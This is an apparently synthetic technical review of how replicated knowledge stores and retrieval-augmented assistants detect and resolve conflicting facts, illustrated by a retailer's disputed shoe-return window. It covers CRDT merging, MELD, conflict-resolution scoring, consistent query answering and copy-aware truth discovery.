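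The system now has to keep both versions until something resolves the conflict. Here a program could resolve it by comparing each version with their common ancestor, [7, 0]. The policy team changed only the number and the employee changed only the spelling, so the program can combine the two edits. It takes the higher value of each counter, [8, 1], then adds one to the shared store's counter for its own edit, giving [9, 1]. If both the team and the employee had changed the number, the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

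Version vectors need no clocks, but each copy needs a unique identifier. *Version stamps* (Almeida, Baquero and Fonte, 2002) points out that assigning these identifiers requires some form of global configuration or naming protocol. The vectors, like the version numbers in a quorum read, can't rank the staff note against the policy because the two are separate records.

### What set union settles

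A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids choosing between concurrent updates by defining a merge that gives the same result on every copy. Shapiro and colleagues prove that copies converge if updates only ever move the data "upwards" in some ordering, and merging two states gives the lowest state that is at least as high as both. Such a merge has three properties:

- **Commutative:** merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A.
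- **Associative:** the grouping of merges doesn't matter.
- **Idempotent:** merging the same state twice changes nothing.

The copies therefore tolerate messages that arrive late, out of order or more than once, as long as every update eventually arrives.

The grow-only set is a simple example. Users can add elements but never remove them, and a merge takes the union. If the shared store contains {14 days}, the northern branch {45 days} and the staff-note store {60 days}, every store ends up with {14 days, 45 days, 60 days}, whatever the order of the merges. The stores then agree on which claims are in the set, but they still need another way to determine whether 45 days applies only in the north and whether anyone should still follow the staff note.

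To allow removals, a designer can keep tombstones in a second grow-only set, which hides the removed elements from users. Shapiro and colleagues list several possible rules for cases where one user adds an element while another removes it. The addition could win, the removal could win, or the machine with the highest network address could win. All of these rules make the copies converge, so convergence alone is little evidence that the result is right.

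*CodeCRDT* (2025) reports the same gap in a system where several agents write code together. The shared text always converged, but a manual check of 60 of the 600 runs found semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same variable. The paper estimates their rate at 5–10%, but also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures are inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear.

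*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) adds a way to show such conflicts to agents. It merges claims by set union, then groups the active ones by subject and attribute. If an attribute should have only one value but has several, StateFuse lists them as an explicit conflict. An agent may choose one value for its current task, but this doesn't change the stored claims.

On 282 questions with conflicting facts, keeping the latest fact was as accurate as StateFuse (97.5%), mainly because the benchmark usually counts the latest fact as correct. But StateFuse showed the conflict every time, which the latest-fact method never did. Declining to answer close conflicts reduced accuracy to 64.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers only from 2.5% to 2.1%. Caution helped more when agents could check a fact before acting. In 50 synthetic tasks of this kind, cautious agents that saw the conflicts succeeded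 in all 50, while agents that saw only the latest value succeeded in 30. A plain list of all the values worked as well as StateFuse in both tests.

StateFuse can also retract a claim by its meaning, for example "shoes, return window, 30 days", without knowing its identifier. The retraction applies even to copies of the claim that arrive later, so an offline branch can't bring the old rule back. However, if the retailer went back to a 30-day window next year, the old retraction would suppress the new rule too, unless the claim's key or value included its start date.

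### How MELD decides

Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, combine a CRDT with a procedure that compares the meaning of claims. Each store keeps its own collection and runs the procedure whenever a claim arrives from another store. The procedure uses three signals to compare the incoming claim with one that the store already has:

- **Scoped key (κ):** a hash of the claim's standardised text and its scope. κ is 1 if the two hashes match and 0 otherwise.
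- **Embedding similarity (σ):** the cosine of the two claims' embeddings.
- **Inference verdict (χ):** whether a natural-language-inference model finds that the incoming claim contradicts the existing one.

MELD also checks whether the claims have compatible contexts, meaning the same scope, overlapping periods of validity and compatible freshness. It then goes through six rules in order and applies the first that fits:

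1. **Reject** the claim if it is too old or its status is no longer active.
2. **Insert** it as new if no active claim in the store has the same key or a similarity of at least 0.12. Otherwise, pick the best match for the remaining rules.
3. Record a **conflict** if the inference model finds a contradiction.
4. **Merge** the claims if their keys match and their contexts are compatible.
5. **Merge** them if their similarity is at least 0.90, their contexts are compatible and the incoming source has at least as much authority as the existing one.
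6. **Relate** them in all other cases, which means keeping both with a link between them.

The best match for a new claim is a claim with the same key if there is one, and otherwise the most similar active claim. If that match doesn't contradict the new claim but fails a condition for merging, MELD looks for another claim that meets all the conditions.

When MELD merges two wordings of the same claim, it keeps the existing one active and marks the incoming one as deprecated, with a link to the existing claim. If two claims conflict, both stay active. In every case, MELD writes an authenticated record called a Patch, which lists the decision, the affected claim and the checks behind the decision. Only a Patch can change the store, so an auditor can later see why MELD merged two claims.

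Suppose the retailer's shared store contains "Customers can return shoes within 14 days" with the scope "all shops". The similarity scores below are invented.

| Incoming claim and scope | σ | Contradiction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, all shops | 1.00 | No | Merge (rule 4) |
| "You have two weeks to bring shoes back", all shops | 0.93 | No | Merge (rule 5), or relate if the source has less authority |
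| The same sentence, northern branch | 1.00 | No | Relate (rule 6), because the scopes differ |
| "Customers can return shoes within 45 days", northern branch | 0.96 | Yes | Conflict (rule 3) |
| "Returns: 60 days", no scope | 0.58 | Yes | Conflict (rule 3) |
| "Customers can return shoes within 30 days", marked deprecated | – | – | Reject (rule 1) |
| "Returned shoes must be unworn", all shops | 0.47 | No | Relate (rule 6) |
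| "The northern branch opens at 09:00", northern branch | 0.05 | – | Insert (rule 2) |

The northern branch's 45-day rule counts as a conflict even though it is valid, because MELD tests for contradiction before it compares scopes. Lovén and colleagues chose this order deliberately. The link records both scopes, and a later step decides whether the contradiction matters. This protects the local rule from being overwritten, but the retailer would have to filter out permitted exceptions to avoid an alert for each one.

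MELD rejects the 30-day claim only because that claim is already marked "deprecated". If the mobile assistant's store hasn't received that status, the 30-day claim is still active there. When the 14-day rule arrives, MELD records a conflict and leaves both claims active. A newer claim doesn't automatically replace an older one, so the policy team has to publish a supersession link along with the new rule.

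MELD may also miss conflicts because it normally compares a new claim with only one existing claim. If the store contains both the 14-day and 45-day rules, and the staff note is more similar to the 45-day rule, MELD records the contradiction with that rule but doesn't test the note against the 14-day rule.

The most harmful error would be a missed contradiction between similar sentences. If the inference model fails to detect that 14 days contradicts 30, a store with the old rule treats the new rule as a paraphrase and deprecates the new one. MemClaw's duplicate filter has a similar fault. Missed contradictions are a real risk for return windows because a conventional inference model missed nearly all contradictions about deadlines in the CLASH tests. Comparing the extracted numbers would be a simple safeguard here also.

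### Agreement on status

Each claim in MELD has one of four statuses, in a fixed order:

active < deprecated < overruled < revoked.

People and programs change a claim's status by adding a link, never by editing the claim itself. The links form a grow-only set, and a claim's status is the highest one that any valid link gives it. If one link deprecates the staff note and another overrules it, every store that has both links marks the note as overruled, whichever link came first.

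An authority gate limits who can change a status. Each link carries its author's scope and authority level, and a link from the northern branch can't overrule a national policy. MELD accepts all authenticated links into the set but ignores unauthorised or outdated ones when it calculates a status. If it checked links against the claim's current status on arrival, the result would depend on the order in which they arrived. Lovén and colleagues tested this with competing links that overruled and revoked a claim. Checking on arrival produced one status in 101 of 200 delivery orders and the other in 99. Checking at reading time produced "revoked" in all 200.

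Because a status can only rise, a deprecated claim can't become active again. MELD's key contains the text and scope but not the dates, so if the retailer went back to 30 days and used exactly the same sentence, the new claim would apparently inherit the old one's status. As with StateFuse, the start date should be part of the claim.

Stores with the same status links agree on every status, but the links can depend on the order in which claims arrive. Lovén and colleagues give the example of a European store whose policy is to retain customer data for seven years. If a European paraphrase arrives before the same sentence with a US scope, the paraphrase merges with the policy and the US claim stays separate. If the US claim arrives first, it becomes the closest match for the paraphrase. Because their scopes differ, MELD relates the two instead of merging the paraphrase with the policy. Only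 91 of 200 random delivery orders produced the intended graph. The search for another match should prevent this error, so the test may have used a version of MELD without that search, or the paraphrase may have scored just under 0.90.

In a larger test with 16 claims, 177 of 200 delivery orders each produced a graph that no other order produced. The search results also varied for every test query, so users could notice the difference.

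MELD's published rules also seem to allow two stores to hide the same fact. Suppose the website's store receives "14 days" first and deprecates "two weeks" as a paraphrase, while the mobile store receives them in the opposite order and deprecates "14 days". Each store has one active claim, but after they exchange links, both claims are deprecated everywhere. The retailer could avoid this by using a fixed rule to choose which wording survives, such as keeping the claim with the smaller hash.

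### What the tests of MELD found

Lovén and colleagues first tested whether merging makes facts harder to find. They divided the evidence for 200 HotpotQA questions among three stores, with some facts paraphrased in more than one store, then merged everything with MELD. After merging, the first five search results contained 63.0% of the necessary facts, compared with 61.9% for a single central store and 59.5% for a plain union of the three. The difference from the central store was within the five-percentage-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence.

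MELD outperformed the union because paraphrases took up some of the union's first five results. With 20 results, this advantage disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that MELD removes duplicates without losing facts, but not that it handles contradictions well.

MELD was tested on 104 pairs of claims, 26 for each of four correct decisions: merge, relate, conflict and unrelated. It wrongly merged one of the 78 pairs that should stay separate, though with so few pairs, the true rate of wrong merges could be as high as 6.9%. Without the inference model, it wrongly merged seven. It also missed about a quarter of the real paraphrases, which is less serious because it only leaves duplicates in the store.

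MELD found 25 of the 26 contradictions, but about eight of its 33 alerts were false (a precision of 0.76). The low similarity threshold of 0.12 was essential, because checking only pairs with similarity above 0.90 reduced the share of contradictions found from 96% to 23%. In a small sample closer to real text, MELD found all eight contradictions among 48 pairs, but only 38% of its alerts were correct. Like other detectors, it would probably produce mostly false alerts on real stores with few contradictions.

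The 104 pairs come from just 26 simple facts, such as the composition of the Sun. Lovén and colleagues set the thresholds by hand using nine other pairs with similar vocabulary, one of which was also in the test. The thresholds worked less well with a different embedding model, so the retailer would have to set new ones using pairs of its own policies.

The evidence that copies will agree on status is stronger, because agreement follows mathematically from set union and the tests only had to confirm that the program works. In each of 30 trials, three machines received different status links during a simulated partition and all the links afterwards. MELD's copies agreed again in all 30 trials, compared with 11 for last-writer-wins.

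That comparison is somewhat unfair to last-writer-wins, because the tested version kept whichever link arrived last on each machine. Three machines that receive two links in random order would all end up with the same link a quarter of the time. A version with timestamps would also have converged in every trial, though it could still have kept the wrong status.

MELD uses anti-entropy to recover lost messages. Its stores exchange digests, short summaries of which links they have for each claim, and fetch any links they lack. In a simulation with 12 stores and 10% of deliveries lost, the largest group of stores with identical statuses averaged 11.7% of the total. One round of digests, about 34 kilobytes of data, raised this to 100%. The method works as long as at least one reachable store has each link.

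All these guarantees depend on participants being honest. Anyone with the group's shared key can publish a false claim or assert authority they don't have, and MELD would spread the resulting status as reliably as a correct one.

### Letting a program choose the winner

MELD preserves contradictions for someone to resolve later. *LatticeMind* (2026) shows them in each claim's status, which can be proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Other systems try to leave fewer contradictions unresolved by choosing one claim when the evidence is clear enough.

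Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this with a fixed formula and no language model. Their Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT) scores each claim as

Ψ = (*R* + *C* + *T*)/3,

where *R* measures how recent it is, *C* the quality of its evidence and *T* the source's past reliability in that subject area. By default, *R* halves every 24 hours. *C* is up to 0.90 for a database record and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported statement. CRT ignores the agent's own confidence. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps the existing claim active and stores the other as a pending alternative.

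In the earlier example, the southern branch fixed a spelling error an hour after the policy change. The official 14-day record might have *R* = 0.97, *C* = 0.90 and an invented trust score of *T* = 0.90, for a total of 0.92. The branch's newer edit might have *R* = 0.99, *C* = 0.30 and *T* = 0.50, for a total of 0.60. CRT would keep 14 days, whereas last-writer-wins would restore 30.

The northern branch's 45-day rule would fare worse. If it dates from March, its recency is almost zero, so it scores only 0.60 even with the same evidence and trust scores as the policy. If both rules share a key, CRT archives the valid local rule. A formula that rewards recency doesn't distinguish an old exception that still applies from an outdated one, so the key has to include the scope here too.

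In a test with 495 questions answered from conflicting web sources, last-writer-wins decided 443 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 54 of them (12.2%). CRT decided only 102 cases and made this error in 4 (3.9%), but it reached the right answer only about 43 times, compared with 170 for last-writer-wins. In a larger synthetic test, wrong overwrites fell from 777 with last-writer-wins to 254 with CRT, or from 23.3% to 12.7% of decided cases. CRT is worthwhile if a wrong overwrite does much more harm than a delay and someone is available to handle the undecided cases.

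HiCoMER, described in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2026), learns how to apply a different rule, which gives team decisions priority over individual records. In one of the paper's examples, a research team stops work on a compound because of its toxicity, while a lab member's log from the same week still describes preparing it for another experiment. An assistant that finds only the log might recommend going ahead with the experiment.

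When new records arrive, HiCoMER first compares individual records with the team's decisions from the same period, then uses the result to check related older records. For each one, a trained language model chooses a relation (compatible, neutral or contradiction) and an action (keep or revise), and writes a new version if necessary. The system keeps the original text alongside the revision. A second model ranks search results by relevance and whether they still appear valid. If contradictory records remain, the assistant receives the one with the higher priority, and team records normally rank first.

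In simulated projects on acute lung injury, 14.2% of HiCoMER's first five search results were outdated, compared with 28.6% for Mem0, a commercial memory system, and 45.8% for ordinary embedding search. HiCoMER also found 84.9% of the relevant team decisions, while Mem0 found 70.8%. Seventeen people with research experience rated the accuracy of HiCoMER's memory 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for Mem0.

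Shi and colleagues had GPT-5 create the projects from 53 published papers and inserted 621 conflicts. They reserved separate papers for testing, but training HiCoMER on the same kind of data probably gave it an advantage over general-purpose systems. Even so, about 9% of its relation and action labels were wrong.

Giving team decisions priority works for questions about what to do, but not always for questions of fact. If the team has declared a kettle safe and a clerk records that one caught fire, HiCoMER might revise the clerk's observation to fit the team's decision. It could also rewrite the northern branch's 45-day rule if the retailer classified branch rules as individual records. The original text would remain stored, but assistants would search the revised version. A safer version would let team decisions override plans and instructions but leave observations unchanged, and would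 send any conflict between a decision and an observation to a person.

### When to merge, replace, keep both or ask

None of these systems can work out from the text alone whether a branch has permission to make an exception or who owns a policy. The retailer has to record both, and can then use fairly simple rules.

| Situation | What to do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, scope and period in different words | Merge, keeping both sources in the provenance | "14 days" and "two weeks" |
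| The owner publishes a later version of the same rule | Replace the old version and keep it on record | 14 days replaces 30 |
| Different values for different scopes, with permission for a local exception | Keep both with their scopes | 14 days nationally, 45 in the northern branch |
| Concurrent edits to different parts of one record | Combine them | The new number and the corrected spelling |
| Concurrent edits to the same value, or an unknown scope, period or owner | Send the case to a person | The 60-day staff note |

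Replacement needs the strictest conditions because it removes a claim from ordinary search results. A supersession link should identify the old claim, the new claim, the link's author, the scope it affects and the time it takes effect. The system should accept the link only from someone with authority over that scope. A recent date or a high similarity score is not enough to justify replacing a claim.

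The new claim may cover only part of what the old one covered. If the 14-day limit applied only to sale shoes, the retailer would have to narrow the 30-day rule instead of ending it. The retailer also has to keep the old rule and its dates on record, since a customer who bought shoes before 09:00 may still be entitled to 30 days.

The policy team should state in each new version of a national rule whether local exceptions continue. If version 8 sets a limit of 14 days "unless a branch has an approved exception", the northern branch keeps its 45 days. If it sets 14 days "in all shops without exception", the same publication should include a link that ends the branch's rule. If the wording leaves this unclear, the exception can stay on record while the branch manager and the policy team decide.

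The person who receives the staff note should see both claims, their sources and dates, and the reason the program couldn't decide. That person's answer should be saved in the knowledge store as a scope, an end date or a link showing which claim replaces the other, so that the next program to find the note doesn't send it for review again. For example, the note needs an end date if its author meant last Christmas, or a shop's name if it describes an approved exception in that shop. Until the answer is recorded, the 60-day claim should stay marked as disputed, and assistants need a separate rule for what to tell customers.

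## Answering when a contradiction has not been resolved

Finding the author of the staff note may take days, and customers will keep asking about returns in the meantime. Some of their questions have the same answer whether the window is 14 days or 60. For the others, the retailer has to decide what its assistants should say.

### Answers that hold either way

In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) defined which answers are still reliable when a database breaks its rules. A repair is a version of the database that obeys the rules and differs from the original by a minimal set of additions and deletions. An answer is consistent if it holds in every repair.

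*Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* (Wijsen, 2019) gives an example in which two records list the same supplier with a status of 10 and of 15, although each supplier may have only one record. Deleting either record produces a repair. The supplier's status is 15 in one repair and 10 in the other, but in both it ranks below another supplier with a status of 20.

If the retailer allows only one return window per scope and the staff note applies to all shops, there are two possible repairs. One keeps the 14-day claim and the other keeps the 60-day claim. Deleting both would also end the contradiction, but it isn't a repair because it deletes more than necessary.

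| Question | If 14 days is right | If 60 days is right | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return this after 10 days? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can I return this after 30 days? | No | Yes | None |
| Can I return this after 70 days? | No | No | No |
| How long do I have? | 14 days | 60 days | At least 14 days |

To decide whether a return is allowed after *n* days, a program needs only the smallest and largest limits among the active claims. It can safely answer yes if *n* is no more than the smallest limit, and no if *n* is more than the largest. Otherwise, neither answer is safe.

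This shortcut matters because the number of repairs doubles with each separate two-sided dispute, so twenty disputes produce 2<sup>20</sup> repairs, about a million. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* describes the 1999 paper's approach, which rewrites a question so that an ordinary search of the unrepaired data returns only consistent answers. According to Wijsen, some questions that combine several tables are coNP-complete even under simple rules, so no known method answers them quickly on every large database. Questions about a single return window are among the easy ones.

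After 10 days, the safe answer is yes, whatever the scope of the note. If the note covers only one branch, or only last Christmas, the 14-day rule applies in all other cases and the answer is still yes.

However, a safe answer can still be wrong if the assistant lacks a relevant claim. Suppose a third document excludes sale shoes from returns and the search misses it. The assistant would then tell a customer with sale shoes that a return after 10 days is allowed. To avoid this, the assistant should fetch every active claim about returns instead of the five most similar chunks.

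Each claim must also keep its conditions. If the policy offers a refund and the staff note offers only store credit, the assistant can safely answer "Can I return this after 10 days?" but not "Will I get my money back?"

### Policies for the remaining questions

A customer who asks on day 30 needs some reply. The retailer has at least six options.

| Policy | Information required | Reply on day 30 | How it fails |
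|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the official source | Who owns the rule, and its current version | "No, the limit is 14 days" | The note records an approved exception, or the official version contains a mistake |
| Prefer the newest claim | When each claim took effect | Depends on the date of the note | An edited copy of an old rule looks new, or an old exception still applies |
| Weigh sources by reliability | Each source's record, and which sources copy others | Probably "no" | Copies count as extra votes, or a usually reliable source is wrong this time |
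| Report both | Both claims, with their sources and dates | "The policy says 14 days, but a staff note says 60" | The customer can't tell which to follow |
| Ask for the missing scope | Which detail would settle the matter | "Which shop did you buy them from?" | The customer doesn't know what the note's author meant |
| Decline | That no safe answer exists | "I can't confirm this, so a colleague will check" | Customers wait, and staff get more work |

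Asking the customer works well for the northern branch, because customers know where they bought their shoes and the 45-day rule has a clear scope. It doesn't help with the staff note, because the note doesn't state its scope and the customer can't supply what the note's author left out.

Reporting both claims suits employees better than customers, because a branch manager may recognise the note, while a customer would have to guess which claim is right. Giving both figures may also fail to protect the retailer, as the Air Canada case showed.

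An assistant that declines too readily withholds many correct answers, as the StateFuse tests showed. It can often give the safe part of an answer and decline only the rest: "You have at least 14 days. I can't confirm a longer period, so a colleague will check." The retailer should then treat the date of the question as the date of the return request. Otherwise, if the true limit is 60 days, a customer who asks on day 58 could miss it while waiting.

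The retailer could also honour 60 days until it settles the dispute. That would be a business decision about who bears the cost, and it would not make the note correct.

These answering policies can be combined. For return windows, a sensible order is to give the safe answer if there is one, ask which shop the question concerns if branch rules differ, and otherwise follow the official policy while someone checks the note. In database terms, following the official policy is a preference between conflicting records. It rules out the repair that keeps 60 days, so the answer to the question about day 30 is "no". The reliability of that answer depends on how good the reason is for preferring the official policy.

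### Recognising the kind of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right reply depends on why the sources differ. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with an average of about nine search results each. Human annotators sorted the questions into five types, each with its own desired response:

- **No conflict** (161 questions): answer directly.
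- **Complementary information** (115): combine the compatible answers.
- **Conflicting opinions or research results** (115): describe the disagreement neutrally.
- **Outdated information** (62): give the most recent answer.
- **Misinformation** (5): ignore the false source.

With an ordinary prompt, models responded in the desired way to 59–68% of the questions. When a question had a single correct answer, they included it 87–92% of the time, so they often had the right fact but presented it badly. For example, a model might describe an outdated figure and its replacement as two sides of a debate.

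Telling the model the correct type of conflict improved its behaviour by 24 percentage points on average. When the model had to identify the type first, the gain was only 9 points, and the best model identified only 65.3% of types correctly. Identifying the type first helped Gemini 2.5 Flash most with conflicting opinions, where its score rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions without a conflict, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, so looking for disagreement can make answers worse when there is none.

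The search results came from different websites, but one model received them all in a single prompt. The test therefore doesn't show whether assistants with separate stores would agree. It also leaves out clarifying questions, which Cattan and colleagues set aside in favour of one combined answer.

*ConflictRAG*, from May 2026, describes a system that chooses a method for each kind of conflict. It retrieves five passages, which form ten pairs, and a small classifier checks each pair using embeddings. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, a language model checks the pair instead. The system then handles three types of conflict:

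- **Temporal:** it prefers the latest source and mentions the change.
- **Opinion:** it presents all the views with their sources.
- **Factual:** it scores the sources and relies on the best one.

To score sources, a language model rates each one from 0 to 1 for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. Criteria on which the sources differ more get more weight, so if all the sources are equally recent, recency has no effect. If *D*<sup>+</sup> is a source's distance from an imaginary source with the best score on every criterion, and *D*<sup>−</sup> its distance from one with the worst scores, its final score is

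*D*<sup>−</sup> / (*D*<sup>+</sup> + *D*<sup>−</sup>).

In 200 factual conflicts, this method chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that chose directly and 53.4% for random choice. But the authority rating comes from a model's reading of the source, so a confidently worded staff note could get a high rating. The retailer could replace that rating with its own record of who owns each rule.

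The tests compared the method with six alternatives on three datasets. ConflictQA contains evidence that contradicts what models learned in training, NQ-Conflict has 500 questions, most with conflicts that GPT-4o inserted, and AmbigQA has 1,000 ambiguous questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
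| Using only the top passage after reranking | 52.3 | 55.8 | 49.1 |
| Self-RAG, which adds self-assessment | 47.8 | 52.1 | 45.2 |
| CRAG, which corrects poor searches | 54.1 | 57.2 | 51.2 |
| Removing contradictory passages with an inference model | 57.8 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| One prompt to detect and resolve conflicts | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| *ConflictRAG* | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

The single prompt achieved most of the improvement over standard RAG. ConflictRAG gained a further 5.3 to 6.1 points, partly because the GPT-4o judge seemed to favour the annotations in its answers. Adjusting for this reduced the gain to 3.1–3.7 points.

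The small classifier mainly saves money. It decided 73% of the pairs without a language model, which cut the cost of detection by 62%. However, the classifier and language model together were 90.8% accurate, compared with 95.1% when a language model checked every pair. A retailer with a few hundred important rules could afford the more accurate option.

All the methods drew on the same pool of passages and used the same model to write answers. Like CONFLICTS, this test covers conflicting passages within one assistant, not separate stores.

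### Copies are not independent witnesses

A known weakness of ConflictRAG's consistency rating is that it can favour an incorrect majority. If five assistants repeat the same outdated page with the 30-day window, and only the shared store has 14 days, a majority vote would choose 30 days by five to one. But the five answers count as only one piece of evidence, because any error in the page appears in all of them.

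*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses the employers of five researchers to show how copying between sources can make a vote less accurate. A vote among three independent sources found four correct employers and tied on the fifth. Adding two sources that had copied the least accurate one made the vote wrong for three of the five researchers.

Their method gives accurate sources more weight. Suppose a fact has one true value and *n* possible false ones, and a source is right with probability *A*. Each independent source then multiplies the weight of the value it supports by

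*nA*/(1 − *A*).

The probability of a value is its weight divided by the total weight of all values, where a value without support has a weight of 1.

With *n* = 5, a shared store that is right 97% of the time gives 14 days a weight of about 162, and a page that is right 80% of the time gives 30 days a weight of 20. If the page counts once, the probability of 14 days is 162/(162 + 20 + 4), or 87%. If the page's five copies count as independent sources, the weight of 30 days rises to 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, and its probability exceeds 99.99%.

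Shared mistakes help to reveal copying. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over five false values. If they are independent, they give the same false value with probability 0.2 × 0.2/5 = 0.008. If one copies 80% of its values from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 20 times as high. A shared correct value is only 1.2 times as likely with copying as without it, so it is weak evidence of copying.

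Dong and colleagues reduce the weight of likely copies instead of ignoring them, since a copier may also add its own information. At the same 80% copying rate, five sources that certainly depend on one another count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.0016 votes, or about 1.25. In the example, 14 days would then win with 78% probability.

The researchers tested the method on data from 877 online bookstores, which listed author names for 1,263 books. For 100 of those books, they compared the results with the names on the covers.

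| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighing sources by accuracy | 79% |
| Detecting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 89% |

Popularity was a poor guide to a bookstore's quality. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others appeared to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

Copy detection would probably work less well inside a company. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that it is ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, add that a copier that updates slowly can look independent because its data differ from the original, while an independent source that updates slowly can look like a copier.

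Dong and colleagues' basic method also assumes that facts don't change. The outdated returns page was correct until 09:00 and may come from a store with an excellent record, so a high accuracy score would wrongly give it more weight.

The retailer usually doesn't need to infer which claims were copied, because its provenance records show where each claim came from. A program can group claims by their original document and count each group once. Copy detection would still be useful for text that an employee retyped without naming the source.

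Some kinds of repair also depend on the number of copies. Wijsen describes cardinality repairs, which change as few records as possible. With five records of 30 days and one of 14, a cardinality repair deletes the 14-day record. The 1999 definition allows a repair to keep either value, so the number of copies doesn't decide between them.

### Agents that compare passages

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, which gives each retrieved document to a separate agent. Each agent first answers from its own document alone. Another model call summarises the answers, and the agents may revise theirs after reading the summary. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer. The aim is to keep a valid answer that appears in only one document.

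Wang and colleagues tested MADAM-RAG on RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions, each with several valid answers and up to two documents containing false answers. A response had to include every valid answer and no false ones. With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG succeeded on 34.4% of the questions, compared with 32.6% when one model read all the documents together. The difference was larger on FaithEval, where each question has one correct answer and some documents are false, at 43.1% compared with 27.3%. MADAM-RAG's performance still fell as the number of false documents grew.

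The agents all run on the same model and receive documents from one search, so this isn't a test of separate stores either. Copies remain a problem because five copies of the outdated returns page would get five agents. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a later comparison of RAG designs, includes a more favourable case for MADAM-RAG, in which one of ten agents has a poisoned document and the other nine have correct ones. With enough outdated copies, nine agents could have the wrong document and only one the correct one.

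Several agents that read the same documents are even less independent. *MASS-RAG* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to summarise the retrieved documents, another to extract quotations and a third to reason about them. With Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 73.1% to 76.7%. The agents may catch one another's reading errors, but if all three report "30 days", the retailer still has only the evidence in those documents.

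### Retrieved text against the model's memory

A model's memory can also conflict with the text it retrieves. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) measures this conflict with three signals. One embedding model measures whether the question and the retrieved text concern the same topic, and another measures whether they agree factually. The third signal estimates whether the model can answer from memory. A small trained component converts the signals into vectors and adds them to the prompt.

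On a dataset that Ye and colleagues built from 5,000 Wikidata facts, the system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3 out of 100. The best of five alternatives scored 79.1, and a plain prompt scored 71.2. The system's training data also came from Wikidata, which probably helped. On questions from Google users, with only the top search result as evidence, the system answered 54.8% correctly with Llama 3 8B, compared with 51.2% for the best alternative. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.2 points.

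One of the main claims is hard to assess because the printed results contradict it. According to the abstract, misleading text overrides a correct memory 29.3 percentage points less often with the system. The results table marks lower values of this measure as better, but in one typical case the value rises from 19.5 with a plain prompt to 61.9 with the system. The label may be wrong, since the paper elsewhere treats a fall in this measure as a loss.

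The system's behaviour would be risky for return windows, because a model may be confident that 30 days is normal even if the retailer's current policy differs. When the third signal was above 0.7, the models replaced their remembered answer with the retrieved one only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when it was below 0.3. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory above 0.7, but for its own rules the retailer should always prefer retrieved text, as ConflictRAG does when memory and retrieved evidence disagree.

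Sometimes neither the model's memory nor the retrieved text is reliable. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 36,266 multiple-choice questions whose reliable evidence is in memory, in the retrieved text, in both or in neither. When it is in neither, the correct choice is "I don't know". The paper's system, BRIDGE, estimates from the question how much to rely on memory and on search, then compares what each produces. It was 5% to 15% more accurate than the alternatives. Both this test and that of Ye and colleagues examine conflicts between retrieved text and memory, so neither covers disagreement between stores.

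### When agreement hides the conflict

The retailer could tell all its assistants to fetch the shared policy before every answer and ignore conflicting notes. Every customer outside the northern branch would then hear "14 days". A test comparing the assistants' answers would show perfect agreement, even though the staff note would still be in its store.

That may be harmless if the note is left over from last Christmas. But if it records an approved exception in one shop, every assistant will wrongly refuse that shop's customers. Before the common policy, an employee there might have noticed the different answers and reported them. Disagreement with other stores might also have exposed a typing error by the policy editor, such as 41 instead of 14.

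The conflict can also return. During an outage, an assistant that can't reach the shared policy may fall back on its local store and answer "60 days". A new agent that reads the staff notes directly could give the same answer even without an outage.

Assistants that follow the same policy can still disagree if they have different claims. Suppose they all give only safe answers. The website assistant finds two claims about the return window, 14 days and 60 days, while the mobile assistant has only an old copy that says 30. If a customer asks about a return after 20 days, the website assistant declines to answer and the mobile assistant says yes. A "prefer the newest" policy also produces different answers when one store lacks the newest version.

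The retailer should therefore measure agreement between answers separately from unresolved conflicts between stores. For each answer, the log should include the active claims the assistant found, the policy that chose between them and whether a safe answer existed. Customers don't need to see all of this. When *ConflictRAG* left out its notes about conflicts, correctness fell by only 1.3 points, but its transparency score dropped from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. An assistant for branch managers should show such notes, even if the one for customers doesn't.

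The log also shows which conflicts affect the most answers. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions a week about whether they can still return something. If 700 concern the first 14 days and 50 concern returns after day 60, the staff note makes no difference to those 750 answers. The other 250 depend on the unresolved conflict, so resolving it is more urgent than resolving one that affects two answers a week.

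The owners of both claims should receive an alert with these figures and a deadline. If neither responds, the alert should go to someone with authority over both stores, because customers who all get the same answer are unlikely to complain about the underlying conflict.

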